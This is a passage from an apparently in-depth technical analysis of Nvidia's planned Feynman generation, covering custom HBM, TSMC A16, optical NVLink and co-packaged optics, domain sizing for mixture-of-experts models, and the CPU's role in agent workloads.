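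| Power used by the HBM | up to 15% less |
| Area of the interface and its support circuits on the main die | up to 67% less |
| Main-die area available for computing | up to 25% or 30% more |

The last row has two values because the post gives both. Nvidia also writes that the improvements compound to make each chip 30 percent faster, but in decode the extra bandwidth alone would make it that much faster. Nvidia calculates that the power saving would let a one-gigawatt data center run up to 15,000 more 2,000-watt chips. Such a facility could power at most 500,000 of them, so the gain is only about 3 percent.

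The approach predates Nvidia's announcement. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) discussed custom base dies and moving the controller off the processor a year earlier. Marvell, which designs chips for other companies, had also promised up to 25 percent more room for logic from its own custom HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Marvell develops custom HBM memory solutions*. *NVHBM is not a memory revolution* (Weng, 2026) called Nvidia's product an extension of existing custom HBM. It argued that the strategy was new, since Nvidia would now also shape how its customers' own chips connect to memory.

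The manufacturing details are less certain. According to 郑, Nvidia has reportedly asked Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to use base dies made on TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Samsung declined to comment. *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies* (Shaik, 2026) reported that Samsung had agreed. HardverFokusz.hu added that Samsung was keeping its own chip factories ready in case TSMC ran short.

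The request makes technical sense. 陳 (2026), in *NVIDIA輝達NVHBM系列 2*, argued that the memory makers' older processes can't fit such a complex controller into the limited area of a base die. 陳 also warned that the controller makes the base die much hotter. Heat at the bottom of a memory stack is a problem because memory cells lose their charge faster when warm and need refreshing more often.

A more radical idea is to put GPU cores in the base die as well, so that some calculations happen under the data. TweakTown's *The next-gen HBM chips will combine both GPU and HBM* reported that Nvidia and Meta were reviewing such plans with SK Hynix and Samsung. More computing in the base die would make the heat worse. In its August announcement, Nvidia mentioned only the controller.

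### HBM4E or HBM5

Nvidia's 2025 roadmap listed "next-gen HBM" for Feynman, which many readers took to mean HBM5. The 2026 roadmap lists "custom HBM" instead. Tom's Hardware thought this was most likely a variant of HBM4E, while Mujtaba and Jon Peddie Research considered both HBM4E and HBM5 possible.

The disagreement is partly about what the label means. HBM4E and HBM5 are generations of an industry standard that covers both the memory and its interface. A custom base die replaces the standard interface, so Feynman's memory could use the same memory dies as HBM4E without strictly being HBM4E.

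The evidence since August suggests memory dies of the HBM4E generation. Nvidia compared NVHBM with HBM4E, and Shaik describes NVHBM as a custom form of HBM4E. HardverFokusz.hu and 郑 both report that NVHBM uses the sixth generation of 10-nanometer-class memory, which also fits HBM4E. This evidence is not conclusive because the reports are about NVHBM, and Nvidia could still give its own GPU newer memory two years from now.

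If Feynman has sixteen stacks, like the announced Rubin Ultra, and gains the full 30 percent, its bandwidth would be roughly 42 to 83 terabytes per second. The low end adds 30 percent to Rubin Ultra's published 32, and the high end adds it to the 64 that The Next Platform considers the theoretical maximum for that memory. The 200-billion-weight model could then produce at most 420 to 830 tokens per second for one user, compared with 192 on Rubin. The number of stacks is a guess, as is Tom's Hardware's expectation that capacity will exceed 1 TB per package.

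### TSMC's A16 process

According to most reports, TSMC will make Feynman's compute dies on A16, a refinement of its 2-nanometer technology. The main change is that A16 moves the power wires to the back of the chip, where vertical contacts feed each transistor directly. In an ordinary chip, the power and signal wires share the layers above the transistors. As chip features shrink, the power wires get thinner and lose more voltage, and they also get in the way of the signals.

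TSMC calls this Super Power Rail, and the general term is backside power delivery. *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망* (황, 2026) reports that A16 is 8 to 10 percent faster than N2P, TSMC's improved 2-nanometer process, at the same power, or uses 15 to 20 percent less power at the same speed. It also fits 8 to 10 percent more circuitry in the same area. These gains are useful, but doubling performance would have to come mostly from more silicon and better design.

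Backside power is also harder to manufacture. IT之家's *消息称英伟达Rosa CPU采用台积电A16工艺，搭配背面供电技术* (2026) relayed an industry estimate that it needs 15 to 20 percent more polishing than an ordinary 2-nanometer process. Backside power also complicates stacking. To reach the transistors from behind, the factory has to remove nearly all of the silicon that normally spreads their heat sideways. The chip ends up with wiring on both faces, so a second die has to bond to one wired face while heat escapes through the other.

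TSMC's A16 process looks likely to be ready well before Feynman. 황, citing Taiwan's Liberty Times, reported in August that TSMC had finished verifying A16 and planned to start mass production in the fourth quarter of 2026. In mid-November, *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026) still described A16 as a target that had yet to bring in revenue, while Intel was already shipping chips with backside power. A delay of several months would still leave time before the second half of 2028, when suppliers expect Feynman, according to 快科技's *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026).

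The evidence that Feynman will use A16 is decent but indirect. IT之家, citing DigiTimes, and 快科技 both reported on 14 August that the industry expects it, but their accounts are so similar that they probably come from the same report. 快科技 adds that TSMC now plans to process 50,000 wafers a month with SoIC by the end of 2027, up from a target of 20,000 for the end of 2026, partly because of Feynman. That is stronger evidence that Feynman will use stacked dies than that it will use A16, and AMD also accounts for some of the increase.

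NVIDIA didn't name a manufacturing process for Feynman in its own account of the keynote, and the remarks that Tom's Hardware quoted don't mention one either. Jon Peddie Research still listed A16 among the things Huang confirmed at GTC, and DonanımHaber's *Nvidia durmuyor* also presented it as settled. Both were more certain than the evidence allows. Mujtaba's table lists the process as "TSMC A16?", which is about right.

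### Whether Feynman needs eight dies

The Next Platform concluded that Feynman will have at least eight GPU dies per package. It expects Nvidia to use a process of 2 nanometers or smaller and assumes that this requires High-NA lithography, a newer form of extreme ultraviolet chip printing. High-NA machines print finer details by collecting light from a wider range of angles, which requires them to shrink the mask's pattern eight times in one direction instead of four. A mask of the same size then covers only 26 by 16.5 millimeters, or 429 square millimeters, half the usual area. Matching the silicon area of a four-die Rubin Ultra would therefore take eight dies.

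The optics are correct, but the assumption about TSMC is wrong. TSMC's Kevin Zhang said in May 2024 that its existing machines should be able to make A16, and in April 2025 that A14, the next generation, wouldn't need High-NA either. This fits 황's description of A16, in which the front of the chip stays almost the same as in N2P. Moving the power wires to the back doesn't require finer transistors. If TSMC makes Feynman on A16, the GPU's dies can still be as large as 858 square millimeters.

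The starting point of four dies is also in doubt. Shilov (2026) relayed a report that Rubin Ultra will have two dies instead, in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*. If so, the same reasoning would give Feynman at least four.

Feynman may still have eight or more compute dies, though High-NA is no reason to expect that number. Nvidia might prefer smaller dies because a defect then ruins less silicon, and stacking would let it fit eight into the footprint of four.

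### Intel's possible role

Intel makes its own processors and is trying to win other chip companies as customers. It could contribute to Feynman by packaging the dies or by making some of them. Its two main packaging technologies are EMIB, which joins dies side by side with small silicon bridges, and Foveros, which stacks them on a base die. *Analyzing Intel's EMIB and Foveros advanced packaging roadmaps* (Shilov, 2026) dates Intel's first use of such methods to between 2017 and 2019, so the company has plenty of experience with them.

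The claims about Nvidia are weaker. In March, Mujtaba wrote that Nvidia would apparently use EMIB for Feynman, but gave no source. In July, *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* (Mujtaba, 2026) described a deal for wafers as well as packaging. The new evidence was a post on X by a pseudonymous user, who called the source "bulletproof". Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had told investors about long-term agreements and higher spending but declined to name customers.

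The October report, at least, is attributed to a named analyst, Jeff Pu of GF Securities. He expects Nvidia to start using Foveros in the second half of 2028, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az NVIDIA az Intel Foveros technológiáját használhatja* (2026). The timing matches Feynman's expected date, and the technology fits its stacked design. 东方财富网's *英特尔战略奏效* (2026) limits the same forecast to some of Nvidia's packaging work, so Intel might only be a second supplier alongside TSMC.

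Nvidia has run test chips on 18A, Intel's current process, under a US defense program described in *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* (James, 2026). Test chips are an inexpensive way to evaluate a supplier and don't commit Nvidia to anything. In November, Shilov (2026) reported in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* that Microsoft was the first company to commit publicly to EMIB, so Nvidia had made no public commitment to it by then.

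Intel seems more likely to package Feynman GPUs than to make their main compute dies. The reports that TSMC will make those dies on A16 would still hold if Intel assembled some of the packages, but not if Intel had the contract for the dies themselves. DigiTimes reported in January that Nvidia would adopt 14A, Intel's next process, but HardverFokusz.hu puts its debut in the second half of 2028 as well. Feynman's first dies have to leave the factory months before the finished racks ship, so 14A would probably come too late for them.

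## Optical NVLink: joining racks with light

Faster GPUs help a large model only if they can exchange results quickly enough. Nvidia plans to send part of that traffic over optical fiber in 2028. Huang said in the keynote that the Feynman generation would scale up over both copper and optics, but Nvidia has not published a speed for NVLink 8 or said which links will be optical.

### Why copper runs out

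Engineers measure signal loss in decibels (dB), and every 10 dB of loss cuts the power to a tenth. The loss in decibels is proportional to the length of the cable, so the power falls exponentially with length. If two meters of cable lose 20 dB, a hundredth of the power reaches the receiver, and with four meters only a ten-thousandth does. Doubling the signal's frequency also increases the decibels lost per meter by between 40 and 100 percent, depending on how much of the loss happens in the copper and how much in the insulation.

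NVLink has become faster mainly through faster lanes. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that bandwidth per GPU grew more than elevenfold between the first and fifth generations, while the number of lanes rose only from 32 to 36. Each lane went from 20 to 200 gigabits per second, and at that speed copper reaches two meters at most. Active cables, which have chips to strengthen the signal, reach about three meters, according to NAND Research's *NVIDIA Optics Supply Chain*. A rack is around 60 centimeters wide, so a row of eight spans almost five meters, not counting the cable needed to run up or down.

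Another doubling would be harder. Rubin gets its doubling by using each pair of wires in both directions at the same time, which can't be repeated. Today's signals use four voltage levels, so each pulse carries two bits, and a lane of 448 gigabits per second would need 224 billion pulses per second. More levels would allow fewer pulses, but the receiver would have trouble telling the levels apart after a lossy cable.

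Fiber loses roughly a third of a decibel per kilometer, so distances inside a data center hardly matter. The expense comes from converting the signal to light and back. The Next Platform describes the industry's rule as using copper when you can and optics when you must, and considers it as much an economic rule as a technical one. This rule explains Nvidia's dense racks, since GPUs within two meters of the switches don't need optics.

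### One bit's route through the optics

Scale-out networks already use fiber, mostly with pluggable modules at the front of a switch. A driver circuit sends each bit as a voltage from the switch chip to the module, across 15 to 30 centimeters of circuit board or cable. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the electrical loss at up to 22 dB for a lane of 200 gigabits per second. At the maximum loss, less than 1 percent of the signal's power reaches the module.

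Inside the module, a digital signal processor (DSP) reconstructs the damaged signal. The clean signal controls a modulator, which switches the brightness of a laser beam between four levels. At the far end of the fiber, a photodetector turns the light into a weak current, and an amplifier strengthens it. A second DSP cleans up the signal, and more copper carries it to the receiving chip.

Co-packaged optics shorten the copper path. The modulator and detector move into an optical engine, a small stack of one electronic and one photonic die, in the same package as the switch chip. The electrical signal now travels a few centimeters at most and loses about 4 dB. Around 40 percent of its power arrives, so the link no longer needs a DSP.

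The laser sits outside the package in a replaceable module, because lasers fail more often than the other parts and don't tolerate heat well. It sends a steady beam through a fiber into the package, where Nvidia's design uses a micro-ring modulator to put data onto the light. The modulator is a tiny loop of silicon beside a straight light channel. Light of one particular wavelength leaks out of the channel into the loop, and a small voltage shifts that wavelength, so the chip can dim the beam or let it pass. Temperature also shifts the wavelength, so small heaters keep each ring in tune. Shainer (2025), presenting for Nvidia at a chip conference, showed two lasers for every 1.6 terabits per second, compared with eight in a pluggable module.

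### How much power the optics save

Three sets of figures agree fairly well. One watt per terabit per second is the same as one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per bit, which makes them easy to compare:

| Source of the figures | Pluggable module | Co-packaged optics |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, per 1.6 Tb/s | 30 W (19 pJ per bit) | 9 W (6 pJ per bit) |
| Patel and colleagues, per 0.8 Tb/s | 16–17 W (20–21 pJ per bit) | 4–5 W (5–6 pJ per bit) |
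| Meta, testing a Broadcom switch, per 0.8 Tb/s | 15 W (19 pJ per bit) | 5.4 W (7 pJ per bit) |

NVIDIA writes that a pluggable interface often draws 30 watts but doesn't give its speed, which NAND Research puts at 1.6 terabits per second. Patel and colleagues budget 12 to 14 watts for the DSP in a module of that speed, so removing the DSP accounts for roughly two thirds of the 21 watts saved. NVIDIA promises a fivefold power reduction for its newer Ethernet switch, which would mean about 6 watts per port.

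The saving is small for a whole cluster because the scale-out network uses little of the cluster's power. Patel and colleagues calculate that co-packaged optics would cut network power by 23 percent in a three-layer network but total cluster power by only 2 percent. The new switches have enough ports for a two-layer network, which would raise the total power saving to 4 percent. Costs would fall by 3 to 7 percent.

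Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs and was among the first to receive the switches, gives more favorable figures. *NVIDIA's First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports them as 7.0 kilowatts for a conventional switch and 3.95 for the new one. The 3.05-kilowatt difference is more than all 72 pluggable modules in a conventional switch would draw at 30 watts each, so the optics can't explain all of it. Some probably comes from replacing fans with liquid cooling.

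Lambda also calculated that a cluster of 10,368 GPUs would save enough power to run 470 more, or 4.5 percent, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. Patel and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs uses 435 megawatts, or 2.2 kilowatts per GPU including the rest of the equipment. At 2.2 kilowatts each, Lambda could add about 300 GPUs, or 3 percent.

NVLink would benefit much more, because it carries far more data. Suppose each GPU sends 14.4 terabits per second in each direction, the lower estimate for Rubin Ultra, and all of that traffic can leave the rack. Each GPU then needs nine 1.6-terabit modules at each end of the fiber. Pluggable modules would use 540 watts per GPU, or 311 kilowatts for 576 GPUs. Co-packaged optics would use 162 watts per GPU, or 93 kilowatts in total. The 10,368 pluggable modules would also cost over $10 million, at the $1,000 each that Patel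 and colleagues assume for a generic module.

### How eight racks become one domain

A Kyber rack needs only one tier of switches because every GPU has a lane to every switch. According to Patel and colleagues, each switch has 144 lanes, so the rack's 144 GPUs use all of them and leave none for a cable to the next rack.

A second tier solves this. The switches in the rack use half of their lanes for the GPUs and the other half for links to second-tier switches, which connect the racks. Data for a GPU in another rack goes up through a switch in its own rack, across a second-tier switch, and down through a switch in the destination rack. Nvidia plans two systems of this kind, both with eight racks:

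- **NVL576:** 8 Oberon racks × 72 Rubin Ultra GPUs = 576
- **NVL1152:** 8 Kyber racks × 144 Feynman GPUs = 1,152

Adding a second tier takes many more switches. Eight separate Kyber racks have 576 between them. To connect the racks at full speed with the same type of switch, each rack would need 144 instead of 72, because half of each switch's lanes would connect to the second tier. The racks would then hold 1,152 switches and the second tier another 576, for a total of 1,728, three times the original number. Switches with twice as many lanes would halve the total to 864. Nvidia could also provide fewer links between racks than within them, but traffic between racks would then be slower. Nvidia describes both systems as all-to-all, which means that every GPU can reach every other, but not necessarily that they can all do so at full speed at once.

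The number of ports doesn't force Nvidia to stop at eight racks. A two-tier network of switches with *k* ports can connect at most

2 × (*k* ÷ 2)²

endpoints, which is 10,368 for *k* = 144. Cost, reliability and the needs of the models are more likely reasons for the smaller size.

According to Patel and colleagues, Polyphe, Nvidia's Blackwell-based prototype of the 576-GPU system, uses pluggable modules, which made a similar design far too expensive to sell. Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, could in principle join 256 GPUs through two tiers of switches, according to The Next Platform, although the official limit was eight. Nvidia has therefore known for years how to build large domains, but building them at a price customers might pay is new.

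### Whether the GPU itself becomes optical

A fiber needs a converter at both ends, and both ends can be switches. In the simpler design, GPUs send data over copper to the switches in their own rack, and fiber runs only from those switches to the second tier. The alternative is to put optical engines in the GPU package and run fiber all the way.

Nvidia's statements allow both readings. The company writes that NVL1152 will use direct optical links "for rack-to-rack scale-up", which suggests copper inside the rack. But the day after the keynote, Huang told financial analysts that the system would be "all CPO". Patel and colleagues, who reported the remark, still expect copper within each rack and optics on the switches, but add that this could easily change. The Next Platform reads the roadmap the same way. It also suggests that Nvidia uses "NVLink" and "NVSwitch" loosely on the slide, so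 an entry for optical NVLink could just mean an optical switch.

Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026) disagrees and expects optics on the Feynman GPU package itself, leading eventually to domains of 2,304 GPUs. Its account of the roadmap isn't entirely reliable, because in one place it assigns the 1,152-GPU system to Vera Rubin, while Nvidia lists it with Feynman. Counterpoint also considers the NVLink 8 switch undecided. For the links between racks, Nvidia might use optical circuit switching, in which movable mirrors steer the light without converting it to electricity. This saves power but is slow to change routes, so it suits connections that stay in place for a while.

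Optical GPUs wouldn't need to be within two meters of the switches, so they could sit in less crowded racks, and Nvidia could do without the troublesome Kyber midplane. But optical engines take up room. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia's Ethernet switch package needs 36 of them on a base 110 millimeters square, more than twice the area of a Blackwell package. Each engine is also another part that can spoil the assembly, and a failed one could take an expensive GPU and its memory out of service. These risks would add to those Feynman already has from stacked dies and a new kind of memory.

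Nvidia may later use optics-on-interposer, a prototype design that its researcher Nikola Nedovic presented on 13 October 2026 at SEMICON West, a chip industry conference in San Francisco. The design moves the optical engine from the package's organic base to the interposer, the silicon layer that connects the compute dies to their memory (Rojas, 2026, *Nvidia unveils optical interposer chip prototype for future AI servers*). Wires can be much finer on silicon than on the organic base, so more of them fit along the edge of a die.

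Patel and colleagues estimate that today's long-distance drivers move about 0.4 terabits per second for each millimeter of die edge. Short links across an organic base could reach 1.8, and links across an interposer about 10. A 33-millimeter edge would then carry 13 terabits per second with today's drivers and 330 with an interposer, at which point the fibers would become the bottleneck. But the interposer has to be larger, which makes it more expensive and more likely to warp.

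Rojas reported that the technology was still at the research stage, with no product date, and that Nvidia was preparing it for needs beyond 2028. This makes optics on the first Feynman GPUs less likely. Nvidia could still put the optics on the organic base, but it would face most of the risk for a smaller gain.

### Conflicting figures for NVLink 7 and 8

A Blackwell GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions, so a rack of 72 has 130 terabytes per second. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, reported that the figure per rack would rise to more than 1 petabyte per second with Feynman. Part of this roughly eightfold increase comes from the Kyber rack holding twice as many GPUs. Each GPU would get about 7 terabytes per second, roughly four times as much as Blackwell.

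The sources disagree about how much of this increase will already arrive in 2027:

| Rack | GPUs | TB/s per GPU | TB/s per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (NVLink 5) | 72 | 1.8 | 130 |
| Rubin (NVLink 6), March specification | 72 | 3.6 | 260 |
| Rubin (NVLink 6), current specification | 72 | 3 | 216 |
| Rubin Ultra in Kyber (NVLink 7), Patel and colleagues | 144 | 3.6 | 518 |
| Rubin Ultra in Kyber (NVLink 7), The Next Platform | 144 | 7.2 | 1,037 |
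| Feynman in Kyber (NVLink 8), Chen | 144 | about 7 or more | more than 1,000 |

Feynman doubles the speed per GPU if Patel and colleagues are right about Rubin Ultra, but it might be no faster if The Next Platform is right that Rubin Ultra already passes 1 petabyte per second. Counterpoint also gives the 576-GPU system an NVLink 6 switch, although the roadmap lists NVLink 7 for that year.

Patel and colleagues expect the copper inside the rack to limit how fast Feynman GPUs can send data. If the first stretch of each connection is still electrical, optics between the racks can extend the network but can't make each GPU send data faster. A modest increase in speed therefore looks more likely in 2028 than a dramatic one, while the domain grows from 72 or 144 GPUs to 1,152.

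Optical GPUs would remove that limit, because one fiber can carry several wavelengths of light at once. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, 2026) describes an engine from the optics company Lightmatter that sends 16 wavelengths through a single fiber. Two of these engines would give a processor 112 terabits per second of bandwidth, about four times the lower estimate for Rubin Ultra if both figures combine traffic in both directions.

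### What a larger domain does for a model

Mixture-of-experts models would benefit most. Operators spread the sub-networks, or experts, over many GPUs, so each token's data must travel to the chosen experts and back at every layer. Since any GPU may need to send data to any other, a slow link anywhere in the group delays them all.

Engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek estimated the cost of this traffic in 2025 for their V3 model, which sends each token to nine experts per layer. With 32 tokens per GPU, about 7,000 numbers per token, one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, each GPU has to move

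32 × 9 × 7,000 × 3 bytes ≈ 6 megabytes

per layer. At 50 gigabytes per second, the speed of a common network adapter, this takes 121 microseconds. Blackwell's NVLink sends 900 gigabytes per second in each direction and needs only 6.7. Two batches alternate so that one can compute while the other communicates, and the model has 61 layers, so a new token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds on the network and 0.8 on NVLink. One user could receive at most 67 tokens per second in the first case and about 1,200 in the second. These limits come from communication alone, and real systems are slower.

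A larger domain also leaves each GPU with fewer weights to read. V3 has 256 experts to choose from in each of 58 layers, plus one that every token uses. In a 4-bit format, each expert takes up about 22 megabytes. At Rubin's memory bandwidth, and with enough users to keep all the experts busy, the reading times for one pass through the model are:

| GPUs sharing the model | Experts per GPU in each layer | Time to read them in all layers |
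|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 2.1 milliseconds |
| 72 | 3.6 | 0.24 milliseconds |
| 256 or more | 1 | 0.07 milliseconds |

Going from 8 to 72 GPUs saves almost 1.9 milliseconds. Going from 72 to 256 saves another 0.17 milliseconds. Beyond 256 the gain stops, because there are more GPUs than experts and the extra GPUs can only hold copies of experts. Operators could split each expert into pieces, but the GPUs would then have to exchange even more intermediate results.

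Delay reduces the gain further. Every layer needs two exchanges, one to send the tokens to the experts and one to collect the results, so V3 needs 116 per pass. Traffic between racks passes through three switches instead of one and is converted to light and back. If this added half a microsecond to each exchange, which is only an assumption, the total delay would be 0.06 milliseconds per pass, about a third of what the larger domain had saved.

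For a model like V3, a domain of 576 is larger than necessary, and going to 1,152 hardly increases the speed for a single user. A model with a thousand experts per layer could use the larger system. A larger domain doesn't speed up reading the KV cache for a given number of users per GPU, because each GPU still has to read its own users' conversations. Memory capacity isn't a strong argument for a larger domain either. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes in a 4-bit format, about a quarter of the memory in one Vera Rubin rack, though long conversations can fill the rest.

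Prefill and training are more promising because each exchange moves the data of thousands of tokens, so bandwidth matters more than delay. Madhavan makes this argument for larger domains in prefill, but Lightmatter sells the optical links those domains would need.

Measurements so far cover only the step from eight connected GPUs to 72. Patel and colleagues credit the larger domain with much of the performance gain of the first Blackwell racks. NVIDIA cites benchmarks by SemiAnalysis in which a Blackwell Ultra rack delivered 50 times the performance per watt of the older H200. The chips and number formats had also improved, so the benchmarks don't isolate the effect of the larger domain. NVIDIA gives no performance results for Polyphe, which would be the obvious machine for testing whether 576 connected GPUs outperform eight separate groups of 72.

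### Reliability tests and the first large cluster

The best public reliability data come from Meta, which tested 15 of Broadcom's co-packaged switches. Patel and colleagues report that the switches accumulated 15 million port-hours, counting each 400-gigabit port separately, and had no uncorrectable errors in the first 4 million. On average, a port ran for 2.6 million hours between failures, compared with 0.5 to 1 million for pluggable modules.

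Because each switch has 128 such ports, the 15 million port-hours came from a test of only about 325 days. If the average covers all those hours, it is based on about six failures, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 7 million hours. Even the low end is slightly better than the figure for the pluggable modules. Patel and colleagues also point out that this was a laboratory test, without the dust and temperature swings of a working data center, and that a single unrepairable failure could disable 64 ports of 800 gigabits each.

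An optical NVLink domain would need this reliability. At the lower estimate for Rubin Ultra, a system of 576 GPUs has about 41,500 ports of 400 gigabits, counting both ends of every fiber. At Meta's average failure rate for co-packaged optics, one port would fail every 63 hours. With pluggable modules, which last an average of 550,000 hours across all of Meta's data centers, one would fail every 13 hours. An NVL1152 system at the same speed would have twice as many failures. The software therefore has to keep working with missing links. Vera Rubin racks can already run with several switch trays out of service.

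Nvidia's own optical switches are now in service too, though only in scale-out networks. Lambda received early samples in June 2026. On 16 November it announced that the switches connected more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at its Quebec campus (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). Both companies call this the first large deployment of the technology to run production work. They say the technology lengthens the time between interruptions, but Rojas gives no failure rates to support this.

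The lasers are the part most likely to break, and Mujtaba describes 18 removable laser modules on each switch, so technicians can replace a laser without touching the rest. A failed optical engine is a bigger problem because it is attached to the switch package. But the design has far fewer separate parts. Lambda estimates that a data center with 128,000 GPUs would otherwise need 655,000 pluggable modules in its switches.

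The Quebec cluster is good evidence that Nvidia can make and operate co-packaged optics, but weaker evidence for optical NVLink, because a Blackwell Ultra GPU sends nine times as much data over NVLink (7.2 terabits per second) as it sends into the scale-out network (0.8 terabits per second).

### Doubts about optical NVL576 in 2027

Rubin Ultra NVL576 would be the first product to use optical NVLink. Patel and colleagues expected only test quantities of it, with volume production waiting until NVL1152. According to 龙, SemiAnalysis's July posts attributed a probable delay or a small production run to problems with co-packaged optics. Like the report of the Kyber delay, this claim comes from one firm.

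The doubt is plausible given how many optical engines are needed. A single NVL576 system that can send all its NVLink traffic between racks needs more than 10,000 engines of 1.6 terabits each, and equipping a million GPUs this way would take 18 million. In January, Patel and colleagues had already judged that suppliers wouldn't be able to ship tens of millions of optical connections in time for Rubin Ultra, and that Feynman was the more realistic starting point.

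Nvidia is trying to expand the supply of optical parts. The Register's *How Nvidia learned to embrace the light in its quest for scale* (2026) reported that Nvidia had invested billions of dollars in Marvell, Coherent and Lumentum, which make optical and networking parts. Counterpoint expects Nvidia to use the same optical hardware in its InfiniBand, Ethernet and NVLink switches, so making parts for the scale-out switches now on sale also helps suppliers prepare for optical NVLink.

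More suppliers are adapting their products. Ayar Labs, which makes optical chips, announced in June that it was making its products compatible with Nvidia's optical technology, according to Semiconductor Today's *Ayar Labs joins NVIDIA NVLink Fusion ecosystem* (2026). Lightmatter followed two days later, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Lightmatter Joins NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Ecosystem to Advance Optical AI Infrastructure* (2026). NVLink Fusion is a program for companies that build their own AI systems around NVLink, so joining it doesn't show that Nvidia will use either supplier's parts in its own racks.

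In October, Rojas relayed an industry timetable in which production of optical parts for scale-up networks grows in 2027 and customers install them in 2028. On that schedule, there could be a few NVL576 systems in 2027, but most buyers of Rubin Ultra would have to use copper.

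## The Rosa CPU and the work that CPUs do in AI systems

AI agents carry out tasks by running programs and reading the results. Much of their time goes to running these programs on CPUs, and faster GPUs or faster links between GPUs don't shorten that time. Nvidia is designing Rosa, its CPU for 2028, with agents in mind.

### What the CPU does beside the GPUs

A GPU performs huge numbers of similar calculations at once but is poor at ordinary software, which is full of decisions and of steps that depend on one another. The CPU runs that software. It turns incoming text into tokens, groups requests into batches, starts calculations on the GPUs, and moves data between storage, the network and GPU memory.

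The CPU's memory holds data that doesn't fit in HBM. In November 2026 NVIDIA announced a rack with about 300 TB of memory for 192 Vera CPUs, roughly 1.5 TB per CPU. The two Rubin GPUs that share a Vera have a combined 576 GB of HBM.

Vera exchanges data with its GPUs at up to 1.8 terabytes per second, double the speed of its predecessor Grace, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils details of new 88-core Vera CPUs*. That is presumably the sum of both directions, so a GPU can read from CPU memory at 0.9 terabytes per second at most. At that rate, it could read the 100 GB of weights in the earlier example only nine times a second, compared with 192 times from HBM. CPU memory is therefore a poor place for weights in constant use, but it suits the KV caches of paused conversations much better. The GPU could read back a 10 GB cache in about 11 milliseconds instead of running prefill again.

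### One agent request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug:

1. The CPU converts the request and the agent's instructions into tokens. This is usually quick, but Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, cite a case in which it took up to 49 percent of the time before the first token of the answer. Most of the prompt was already in the KV cache, so the GPU had little left to do.
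2. The CPU adds the request to a batch. The GPUs run prefill and decode, and the model writes a command, such as a search for a function in the code.
3. The CPU runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent's mistakes can't damage anything else.
4. The CPU converts the output into tokens and passes them to the GPUs, and the model writes its next command.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, often dozens of times, while the agent reads files, edits them and runs tests.

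The model can't generate its next command until the last one has finished, so the agent makes no progress on the GPU while the CPU works. The operator can keep the GPUs busy with other users' requests in the meantime. But if agents spend 65 percent of their time on tools, keeping 100 requests in the batch takes about 290 agents, and all 290 need memory for their KV caches. GPUs sit idle when there are too few agents, too little memory or too few free CPU cores to keep the batch full.

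NVIDIA argues that time spent waiting for the CPU limits what a data center can earn. This is true when CPUs are scarce, but less so when there is plenty of other work. Demand is also uneven. Adiletta and colleagues describe another 2026 study in which both the CPUs and GPUs in agent servers were underused, except in short bursts when they were nearly saturated.

### How much of an agent's time goes to tools

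Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, timed five kinds of agent on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel CPU and a workstation GPU, and the other had Nvidia's Grace CPU and a faster H200 GPU. These are their results for four of the agents:

| Agent's work | Time on tools, workstation GPU | Time on tools, H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and running code | 25–38% | up to 65% |
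| Answering questions from a 115 GB document collection | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Chemistry with large molecules | 85% | 88% |
| Math with an online calculator | about 12% | about 23% |

The models had at most 32 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models. Small models generate responses quickly, which makes the tools' share of the total time look larger. Two of the five authors also work for Intel, which sells CPUs.

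*AgentCgroup* (2026), another study of coding agents, reports similar figures. The model accounted for only 40 to 45 percent of total task time, environment setup took 31 to 48 percent, and tools took the rest. Once the environment was running, tools averaged 20 percent of the time with the Haiku model and 35 percent with GLM, though their share ranged from 0 to 86 percent on individual tasks. Running tests took most of the command-line time with Haiku and almost half with GLM. Not all of this time is computation, since installing a package also means waiting for a download.

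The tools' share grows as GPUs improve. This follows from Amdahl's law, which NVIDIA cites in its case for Vera: speeding up one part of a job leaves the time for the other parts unchanged. Take a coding task of 100 seconds, 38 of them spent on tools:

| GPU speed | Total time | Share spent on tools | Total time with tools running 1.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 100 s | 38% | 87 s |
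| Twice as fast | 69 s | 55% | 56 s |
| Four times as fast | 54 s | 71% | 41 s |

The faster CPU saves about 13 seconds in every row. That saving is 13 percent of the task with today's GPU but 24 percent with a GPU four times as fast, so a company has more reason to improve its CPUs as its GPUs get faster.

### Vera and the case for fast cores

More cores let a CPU serve more agents, but they don't speed up a single-threaded program. Many of the commands an agent runs are single-threaded, and each has to finish before the next can start. Nvidia therefore designed Vera to keep each core fast even when all of them are busy.

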